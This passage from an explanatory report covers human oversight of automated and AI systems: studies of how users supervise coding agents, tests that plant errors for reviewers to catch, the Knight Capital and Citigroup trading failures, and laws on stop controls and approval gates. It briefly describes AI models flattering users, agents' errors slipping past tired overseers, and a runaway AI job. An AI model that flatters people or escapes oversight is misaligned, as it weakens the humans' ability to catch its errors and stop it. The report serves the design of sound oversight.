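The car had also lost a safeguard that didn't depend on anyone's attention, because Uber's system turned off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency brakes whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with those brakes working, varying how the woman walked. The car missed her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real brakes might have done less well.

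### Experienced users who interrupt more often

Some people who stop approving actions still pay attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how use of the company's coding agent changed with experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

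Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. A beginner approves each action and can refuse a bad one before it starts, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. In the refund shop's terms, the user has replaced the gate with a monitoring loop.

Interrupting a larger share of turns could mean better oversight, but the figures don't establish it, because experts' turns may contain more actions. Suppose a beginner's turn contains five actions and an expert's contains twenty. A beginner who interrupts one turn in 20 then interrupts once every 100 actions, while an expert who interrupts one turn in 11 does so only once every 220 or so. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarized the same data by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

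The reasons for interrupting don't show whether users catch errors either. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17 per cent of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had all the help they needed. Some of these interruptions may have prevented damage, but a count of interruptions also includes those that were just part of working with the agent.

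Anthropic itself offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The product requires approval for every action by default, so part of the change may come from people adjusting the settings. Software is also easier to supervise than most work because a programmer can test code before releasing it, while a clerk can't test a bulk refund in the same way.

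A separate part of the study looked at agents that other companies had built with Anthropic's models. Some human involvement was recorded in 87 per cent of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks have more steps, so checking every step takes more work, but they may also give an agent more chances to make errors that nobody notices.

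Showing that experienced users oversee better requires knowing how many errors the agent made in front of each group and how many of them each group stopped before they took effect. Usage records don't include the number of errors made, but researchers can set that number by planting errors in a test.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Experience with agents may even make people worse at overseeing them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone supervising an agent has to keep track of its plan, remember what it has done and judge each step as an expert would. Extended use of AI gives people less practice at this kind of thinking, so they come to rely on shortcuts. They may assume that a fluent explanation is correct, or that the agent will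 follow its plan exactly.

The paper also describes a danger that Bainbridge's plants didn't have. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired overseers approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training on their approvals will reward those qualities, which will make careful review harder and the next round of approvals worse.

The strength of the evidence varies from step to step. Mitchell and colleagues cite many studies of people relying too much on AI, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model's help. They also cite reports from programmers who find it hard to stay attentive. But writing an essay is different from reviewing a refund, and little of this evidence directly measures whether people who supervise agents for months catch fewer of the agents' errors. Mitchell and colleagues infer the possible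 training effect from known problems, such as models that learn to flatter their users.

One objection is that people will learn to oversee agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Their reply shows that overseeing an agent is harder than judging search results, but it doesn't rule out people getting better at it.

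Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The authors agree that these help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can increase undeserved trust, and that no screen design eliminates the effects of a long shift. Others expect well-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary. The authors answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that ratings from inattentive people are a poor way to build them.

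Some of the remedies are up to the developer and others to the employer. A developer can ask the overseer to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't influence it. It can also group related actions for review together and leave mechanical checks to a program. An employer can schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. It can also avoid assigning approvals to anyone who benefits from them, and drop targets that reward speed.

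The refund shop could combine several of these methods with little extra work. Each morning, every clerk could decide ten refunds from the order records before seeing what the agent proposed. This would keep the clerks in practice, and the shop could review the disagreements to find mistakes by either the clerks or the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues present these measures as options to choose from and acknowledge drawbacks. Early evidence suggests that people may like a system less when it makes them think harder. Tracking how carefully people review is also a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse when deciding promotions.

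### Planting errors in the approval queue

An organization can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by placing known bad requests among the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries, and suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or more training for the reviewer.

People had often proposed keeping operators alert by giving them more to detect. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The shop can reduce this risk by telling clerks that tests exist and by identifying each planted request soon after the clerk has decided on it, so that the clerk knows the agent didn't make that mistake.

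For bulk refunds, the test could work like this:

1. Write bad requests that resemble real ones. Some should do more than the customer asked, since pilots were especially likely to miss conflicts of that kind.
2. Record which requests are planted where clerks can't see it, and have the connection to the bank refuse them even if a clerk approves. Check this refusal before the first test.
3. Insert the requests at random times in every clerk's shift.
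4. Log the decision, how long it took and how many requests the clerk had already reviewed that day.
5. Tell the clerk the answer.

The shop needs more of these tests than it might expect. If clerks catch 3 planted requests out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 36 per cent. If they catch 14 out of 100, the range narrows to about 9 to 22 per cent. If the chain's four reviewers together handle 100 requests an hour for eight hours a day, and one request in 200 is planted, there are four tests a day, so 100 tests take 25 working days.

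Learning whether clerks get worse at catching errors during a shift takes longer. The shop needs roughly 100 planted requests early in shifts and another 100 late in them to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Anthropic's experiment, from 17 per cent to 5. If the shop tests the same clerks at both times, a fall can't be due to careless people reaching the later requests sooner. If it finds a fall, it can try shorter sessions and measure again.

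Planting errors also makes bad requests more common than usual. If one real request in 1,000 is bad, planting one in 200 raises the total to about six in 1,000. Clerks tend to look harder when they see errors more often, so the catch rate measured in the test may be slightly higher than their normal rate. Planting more errors would produce results sooner but make the test less realistic.

A catch rate means little without the rate of false refusals. A clerk who refuses 60 per cent of bad requests and 60 per cent of good ones does no better than someone refusing requests at random. To measure false refusals, a second person who doesn't know the first clerk's decisions can judge a random sample of real requests against the order and bank records.

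Even if a clerk refuses few good refunds, wrong refusals can far outnumber correct ones. If one refund in 1,000 is bad, and a clerk catches 13.6 per cent of the bad ones and refuses 1 per cent of the good ones, only about one refusal in 75 is correct. Colleagues and customers will complain about the other 74. The clerk will learn to refuse less unless somebody also reports which refusals were right.

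Review times are easier to collect, because the software can record them without anyone planting errors. If clerks spend less and less time on each request while their approval rate stays the same, they may have stopped reading the requests or become quicker at the job. The shop should plant more errors before concluding that the clerks are careless.

### Timing the people who watch

The shop needs to know whether a clerk with a stop button notices a fault and how long they take to press the button. It can run a drill by showing a simulated fault on the clerk's screen while the real payments continue safely elsewhere. The software records when the first sign of the fault appeared, when the clerk pressed stop and when the last simulated payment went out.

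To keep the shop's loss within 10,000 dollars, the clerk has 35 seconds to decide, after allowing for the alert and the time the agent takes to stop. An average of 30 seconds wouldn't be good enough if one clerk in five took a minute. The shop should look at the slowest responses, much as nuclear regulators require every crew to finish in time. Even after 20 successful drills in a row, the failure rate could still be up to about 15 per cent.

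The drills should come without notice, including late in a shift and when the clerk is busy with something else, because a clerk who knows when a drill will start will be watching for it. Some drills should imitate a harmless surge in refunds. If the test contains only real faults, a clerk who stops the agent for every surge will score well.

The shop should keep the alert silent in a few drills to learn whether anybody notices a fault from the screen alone, as the operator in Tempe would have had to notice the woman on the road. Given what Bainbridge reported about attention, the clerks may well miss most of these faults. If they do, the shop can rely only on the alert to detect faults, and a program should test it every day.

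If clerks' pay depends on catching planted requests, they may warn each other about them or refuse anything that looks odd. It is better to use the test results to decide how long shifts should be, what the screen should show and how much money the agent can spend before someone checks. If, after several changes, clerks in drills still need a minute to decide, the shop should make the agent issue refunds more slowly until a minute is soon enough.

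## Working through a full case in automated trading

Drills show how people handle simulated faults, but some of the best records of real faults come from share trading, because regulators sometimes publish almost minute-by-minute accounts of what went wrong. Trading rules also require both gates and stops. Automatic limits must block a bad order before it leaves the firm, and in Europe the firm must also be able to cancel orders already in the market. Two costly morning incidents, one in New Jersey and one in London, show how these controls work together and how they fail.

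### Knight Capital and the eighth server

In 2012 the broker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, received customers' orders and sent them on to exchanges, often in smaller pieces. An order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten orders for 100 shares each.

The fault began with old code in SMARS, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). SMARS had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

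In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the same setting activated Power Peg, which sent orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, SMARS made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

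### Where Knight could have intervened

| When | What Knight had | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Unused code on live servers | Deleting or retesting Power Peg |
| From 27 July 2012 | One technician copying the new code | A second technician checking all eight servers |
| 8:01 to 9:30 on 1 August | 97 automatic emails naming a Power Peg error | Somebody whose job was to read them |
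| As each order left SMARS | No adequate check on outgoing orders | Comparing them with the customer's order |
| As the positions grew | A 2-million-dollar limit that blocked nothing | Linking the limit to SMARS |
| After 9:30 | Staff looking for the fault while trading continued | A rule on when to disconnect |

The emails gave Knight almost an hour and a half to find the problem before the market opened. When SMARS processed customers' orders for early trading, another Knight system emailed "Power Peg disabled" to a group of staff. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them.

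Knight's gates were in the wrong place. They checked the 212 customer orders before they reached SMARS, when nothing was wrong with them, and the bad orders began inside SMARS after those checks. A customer's order for 100 shares is in effect permission to trade 100 shares, and SMARS was using the same permission thousands of times. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to SMARS. A cap on order prices didn't help because it exempted orders that arrived before the opening for the day's first auction, as the customers' orders had.

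The most valuable missing control was a limit on total exposure. The unexplained trades collected in an internal account with a limit of 2 million dollars, but nothing stopped SMARS when the account went over it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about 2.5 million dollars a second, so they would have reached the limit in less than a second. If SMARS had stopped there and the loss had stayed in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about 140,000 dollars. The loss would really have been somewhat higher, since orders already at the exchanges could still have gone through. The account also held other kinds of positions, so Knight might have needed a higher limit to avoid stopping good trades on ordinary days. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

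Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where these had come from.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which let Power Peg run on those servers too.

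A smaller accident the year before could have prompted a wider review. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

### What an earlier stop would have saved

The SEC gives Knight's total loss but not how it grew, so any estimate of what a stop would have saved depends on an assumed rate. The table uses three such rates. The first spreads the $460 million evenly over 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. The second assumes the failed repair came at minute 20 and made losses grow eight times as fast, because Power Peg was then on eight servers instead of one. The third assumes half the loss came in the first ten minutes, when markets are often busiest.

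| How the loss grew | Saved by a stop at minute 5 | At minute 15 | At minute 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | $409 million | $307 million | $153 million |
| Faster after a repair at minute 20 | $450 million | $429 million | $251 million |
| Half in the first ten minutes | $345 million | $197 million | $99 million |

A stop at minute 5 would have prevented at least three-quarters of the loss under any of these assumptions. A stop at minute 30 would have prevented between about a fifth and just over half of it, depending on the assumption. These figures assume that the stop works instantly and that the loss is proportional to the shares Knight had traded. A firm can usually sell a small position without moving the price much, so an early stop might have saved more.

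Staff who could see the positions at the opening could probably have disconnected the system within five minutes if they had been under orders to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. Even so, assuming losses accrued at an even rate, Knight would have lost about 51 million dollars. That is hundreds of times the estimated loss with a linked exposure limit, which takes effect within a second, faster than any clerk or trader could act.

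### Citigroup's 444-billion-dollar basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth 58 million dollars to offset part of the risk from a client's order. The order screen accepted either a value in dollars or a number of units of a share index. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial conduct regulator, reports that the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about 7,684 dollars, so the basket came to 444 billion dollars across 349 stocks.

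The trader checked the size, but a data feed was down. Without a price for the index, the software used −1 as the price, multiplied it by 58 million and displayed a value of −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other boxes on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at the box with the wrong value. If the software had shown no value for the basket when the price was missing, the trader would have had a reason to look further.

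At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, reports that 65 of them were blocking alerts. The trader could dismiss the rest with one click, and did. One of the dismissed warnings, at the bottom of the list, should have shown that the basket was over 100 million dollars. Because of the same missing data, it showed only that the software couldn't find the total. A final box then gave the value of what was left of the basket, about 196 billion dollars, and the trader clicked "OK".

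The selling program split the orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes.

Two teams should have been monitoring the trader's orders. The desk that normally monitored such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up. The covering desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and didn't escalate them. While the market fell, its staff answered clients' questions about the drop and searched the news for a cause. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything.

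The trader found the mistake almost by accident at 09:07, when he or she opened a risk screen to check whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade and saw a large and growing position in the wrong direction. It took several attempts to cancel the basket, which stopped trading at 09:10:30. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion worth of shares, at an average of about $100 million a minute, and lost $48 million. At that rate, about a quarter of the sales took place after the trader had seen that something was wrong.

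### How far each control got

The FCA traced the whole 444 billion dollars through Citigroup's systems:

| Control | How it worked | Value kept from sale |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking alerts on the order screen | The trader could not override them | $248 billion |
| 646 dismissible warnings | The trader overrode them together | None |
| Final confirmation box | The trader clicked "OK" | None |
| Checks on entry to the trading system | The system rejected seven orders | $7 billion |
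| Automatic suspensions | The system stopped orders that had started to trade | $163 billion |
| Monitoring teams | Nobody raised the alarm in time | None |
| The trader's cancellation | A person stopped what was left | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls held back 94 per cent of the basket, partly by luck. The seven rejected orders failed because data were missing or markets were closed for the holiday, not because the orders were too big. The dismissible warnings and the confirmation box had no effect, which fits the evidence that people stop reading prompts when they see many.

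The human stop mattered mainly because the selling program spread its orders over the day. After 14 minutes, the trader could still cancel $24.6 billion worth of them. If the program had sent everything to the market at once, there might have been far less left to cancel.

Citigroup's London desk had no block on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had used one since 2013. By the time of the error, that block was set at 4 billion dollars and would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added the same block in London eleven days after the error. It also cut the limit on each order within a basket from 2 billion dollars to 250 million. The 291 orders that passed the first blocks had averaged about 670 million dollars, so the lower limit would have caught many of them.

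Another outdated limit was in a control that suspended trading in a stock after its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup raised the limit from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and didn't review it for more than two years. At 15 per cent, the control suspended only eight of the orders. Citigroup returned the limit to 5 per cent four days after the error.

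The new limits would stop a repeat of this error but not every smaller one. If a trader made the same basket 60 times too large, it would be worth about 3.5 billion dollars and would not trigger the 4-billion-dollar block. Its orders would average 10 million dollars each, so most would probably fall under the single-order limit too. Citigroup can't set the basket limit just above 58 million dollars, because the client's order that morning was worth about a billion. Catching errors between the size of an ordinary trade and the blocking limit still depends on somebody reading a warning. A pop-up that showed one large figure, the value of the whole basket, would have a better chance of being read than one with 711 lines.

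### What the trading rules require

Knight's controls broke a rule that already existed. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It makes brokers keep controls "reasonably designed" to do two things before an order enters the market:

- Block orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset limit on capital or credit.
- Block orders that look wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates.

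A screen that shows positions after the trades, like Knight's, can't meet these requirements, because it doesn't prevent anything. A firm must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first case the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule.

*Title 17* of the eCFR, the continuously updated edition of US federal regulations, still included the rule in July 2026. The rule specifies no amounts, so each firm chooses its own limits. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, describes firms that set limits unreasonable for their business, leave some types of order out of their checks, or run several separate controls without considering the total. The rule does not separately require a stop button, but the SEC read the rule's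 general duty to manage risk as requiring Knight to have clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

European law is more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, covers firms whose programs decide details of an order such as its timing, price or size. Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. The main controls are:

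- **Limits before trading.** The firm must block orders with extreme prices, values or volumes, and cap the number of messages it sends. Every order counts towards the limits as soon as it leaves, so a burst of orders can't slip through before the total catches up.
- **A limit on repetition.** After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches itself off until a designated person switches it back on.
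- **Live monitoring.** Both the trader and an independent risk team must watch the trading, with alerts within five seconds of the event.
- **A kill function.** The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately.

The limit on repetition could have caught Power Peg, which did little except send orders repeatedly. The kill function alone would have helped Knight much less. It cancels unexecuted orders, but millions of Knight's orders had already become trades, and SMARS would have kept sending new ones. A firm therefore has to shut down the faulty program as well as cancel its orders. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to do this without disrupting the market.

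ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's markets regulator, allows a kill function to combine switches and procedures, as long as a single decision can withdraw all the firm's orders or any group of them. Withdrawing only one group depends on another requirement, that the firm can tell which program, trader or client is behind each order.

The limits in RTS 6 still apply, but regulators found that firms interpreted them differently. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, explains that a block isn't a hard block if the trader or trading desk can override it. Traders also shouldn't be able to get round a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. RTS 6 allows a firm to send a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has verified it and a designated person has authorised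 it.

For dismissible warnings, ESMA recommends making the trader do something active, such as re-entering the order details. That might not have helped at Citigroup, where the trader could have typed 58 million into the same wrong box again. Requiring the trader to enter the intended value in dollars, and having the software compare it with the basket's value, would work better. ESMA also recommends alerting monitoring staff when several warnings appear at once, which would give another person a chance to notice the error.

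According to the briefing, trading can be algorithmic even if a trader approves each order before it goes out, so a firm can't use that approval to avoid these rules. The automatic limits apply in addition to the trader's approval.

Citigroup made its error while Britain's version of RTS 6 was in force. The firm had a maximum order value, but the limit was so high that 291 of the basket's 349 orders got past it. The two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of about 62 million pounds for this error and wider weaknesses in its trading controls.

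### What carries over to other fields

Trading has a common unit that many other fields lack. Every share order specifies a stock and a quantity, which software can convert into an amount of money, so a program can add up thousands of orders and compare the total with a limit. The actions of an agent that edits files, sends messages and changes passwords have no such unit. A hospital can limit the dose of each drug, but the total weight of medicine prescribed on a ward is a poor guide to whether any patient is in danger. Software can count actions in almost any field, but a limit of ten emails an hour counts a message with one customer's address the same as one with the whole customer database.

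Mistakes in trading are also easier to reverse than many others. A firm can usually sell shares it bought by accident, though perhaps at a loss, but a hospital can't undo the leak of a medical record. A blocked share order normally means a missed trade, while a blocked prescription can leave a patient without a drug they need, as the warfarin trial showed. Medical limits therefore need a faster way to get exceptions than a trading firm's risk department might offer.

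Even in trading, stopping a system doesn't end the danger. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still held positions of more than $6 billion and could lose money on them if prices moved against it.

Some lessons carry over to almost any field. A check belongs at the last point before an action takes effect, because a fault can arise at any earlier step. In the refund shop, the connection to the bank should therefore compare each refund with the customer's payment, even if an earlier program has already done so. Staff should stop a faulty system before trying to repair it, and someone other than the person who made the request should approve any exception to a limit.

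These cases are less useful for deciding how high a limit should be. Regulators publish detailed accounts of failures, but seldom of the bad orders that limits caught or the good ones they blocked. A firm has to collect that data itself by recording every blocked order and later checking whether it was a mistake. If a limit has blocked nothing for two years, the firm may have made no large errors, or the limit may be set too high, as Citigroup's was. Sending a deliberately oversized order through a test copy of the whole system would show whether the limit still works. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing its systems only one at a time, which could miss gaps between them.

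## Checking a design against legal duties

Several laws now require human oversight of automated systems, but their requirements differ. A law may require a stop control, an approval gate, or only a person who is competent to oversee the system. If a law allows the system to carry on when the overseer does nothing, that law doesn't require a gate.

The shop's refund agent probably falls outside most of these laws. But if the shop also used a program to decide which customers could pay in instalments, that program would have to meet the oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act, because the Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

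### The stop duty in the AI Act

Article 14 of the Act requires whoever supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 4, in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the overseers must be in a position to do. They must understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. They must also be able to:

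- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Neither of these powers is an approval gate. The instalment program could accept and reject customers with nobody monitoring it, as long as a clerk could overrule any decision and stop the program. The power to reverse an output is only needed if some decisions have already taken effect. The whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives suppliers some room to argue about how much control their product needs.

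The stop duty is still strict, because the system has to halt in a safe state. A stop button that left customers with a signed credit agreement and no goods would be hard to defend.

If the program only recommends and a clerk makes every decision, the clerk is a gate, but the shop chose that arrangement and paragraph 4 doesn't require it. The same paragraph would apply if the shop later automated the last step. The Act separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The shop therefore can't comply by buying a product with a stop button and assigning oversight to a temporary clerk who isn't allowed to press it.

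### Two people before anyone acts on a match

Paragraph 5 requires an approval gate for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with a list of banned fans. The stadium may not act on a match, for example by turning the fan away, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The gate applies only to acting on a match, so the cameras keep scanning in the meantime.

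The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. The guard who receives the alert can therefore count as one of the two.

Paragraph 5 requires two confirmations but has no rule for what happens when a reviewer refuses to confirm a match. Read literally, it could let a stadium show a doubtful match to one guard after another until two agreed. A designer who wants refusals to be binding has to add a rule, such as discarding a match as soon as one reviewer rejects it.

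Two reviewers also help less than people might expect. Suppose each one catches 13.6 per cent of wrong matches, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. If they work independently and either can reject the match, together they catch about 25 per cent. They catch fewer if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and tends to follow it, so the requirement to check separately matters more than the number of reviewers.

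The gate doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Because the exception depends on a law, a supplier to police forces has to check country by country.

Another part of the Act sets an approval gate for police use of live face recognition in public places, which a court or an independent authority must normally authorise beforehand. In an urgent case, the police may start first and apply within 24 hours, but if they are refused they must stop at once and delete the results. The refusal then works as a stop control, and it comes too late for anyone the police have already detained.

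### Later dates and an unfinished standard

Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the article without changing its wording. According to the National Law Review, the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, has until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

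Engineering detail is supposed to come from European standards. Using them is voluntary, but once the EU has published a reference to a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In October 2025 the European standards bodies planned to have the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft on human oversight only in August 2026, as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN took public comments until 7 October, so the text may still change.

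The draft has clauses on the time available to react, overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and what to do when it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time. The last clause is welcome because a stop button is sometimes useless. The draft's general categories of oversight are retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Approval gates appear only under biometric identification, in a clause on technical means of preventing unreviewed identifications. A designer who thinks instalment decisions need a gate will probably have to justify it from the shop's own risk assessment.

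### A right to a human after the decision

The instalment program already has to comply with an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

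This right usually works as a right of appeal after the decision. A program rejects a customer, the customer complains, and a clerk then reviews the case. If the customer never complains, the rejection stands. The protection depends on customers knowing that a program made the decision and having the energy to object.

Where none of the exceptions applies, Article 22 comes much closer to requiring a gate, because a person has to take a real part in the decision before it is final. A signature may not be enough, because the EU's Court of Justice held in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the "decision" if the lender relies heavily on it. A shop whose clerk signs whatever the score suggests could therefore still legally be making automated decisions.

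In its 2025 paper, the EDPS sets a higher standard than a right of appeal, because the overseer can step in before an output takes effect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough information to know when to use it, the self-control to act on that knowledge, and intentions that fit the job. A clerk who can overrule the program but loses a bonus for slow decisions has the power to change the outcome but may not have intentions that fit the job.

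### Judgment over the use of force

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last reissued in 2023, sets US military policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human in the loop, though people often say it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that this judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who sends a weapon into a particular area for an hour, against a particular kind of target, may have exercised that judgment before the weapon has found one.

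The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It permits such weapons on the condition that they finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. This limit resembles the train's permission to travel only so far. Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them, a gate that applies to the type of weapon rather than to each shot.

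On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The update was due by 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, a definition that a monitoring loop can satisfy.

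*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine describes humans initiating actions in current practice, and AI initiating them in future systems while people monitor. Asked about it, an official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That can be consistent with the doctrine, depending on which decisions count as critical.

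The legal check also depends on what counts as the weapon. If only the missile counts, a person who fires it at targets picked by software looks like an approval gate, even if they know little about why the software picked them. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would need a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions.

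It also isn't safe to assume that the monitoring will happen. For an October 2026 report, the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines that encourage monitoring are only a memo. But a policy that relies on monitoring instead of approval needs more assurance that the monitoring will take place.

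The June memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend. A supplier of such a system is therefore not supposed to hold a stop control for it.

### California's proposed shutdown power

California is considering nearly the reverse, a law requiring developers to have a stop that the state can order them to use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The order doesn't itself require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. It directed the group to consider whether requiring one for the most advanced models, with ongoing independent checks, would be feasible and effective, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To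 Push Independent Oversight*. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

Recommendations in California would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, and that large developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The recommendations, released on 18 November, are not law, and legislators can't introduce bills until they return on 7 December.

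The state would be slow to order a shutdown. The panel wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, but an official who first hears of a fault from such a report could still be two days behind it. The runaway OpenAI job in September lasted about two and a half hours. A state order might end a danger that a company was allowing to continue, but only the developer's own controls could stop a fast one in time, so the demonstration is the more useful half of the proposal.

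The panel also recommends independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. This testing will be a gate only if the legislature bars a model from going on to the next stage until it passes its test.

### Evidence that a stop or a gate works

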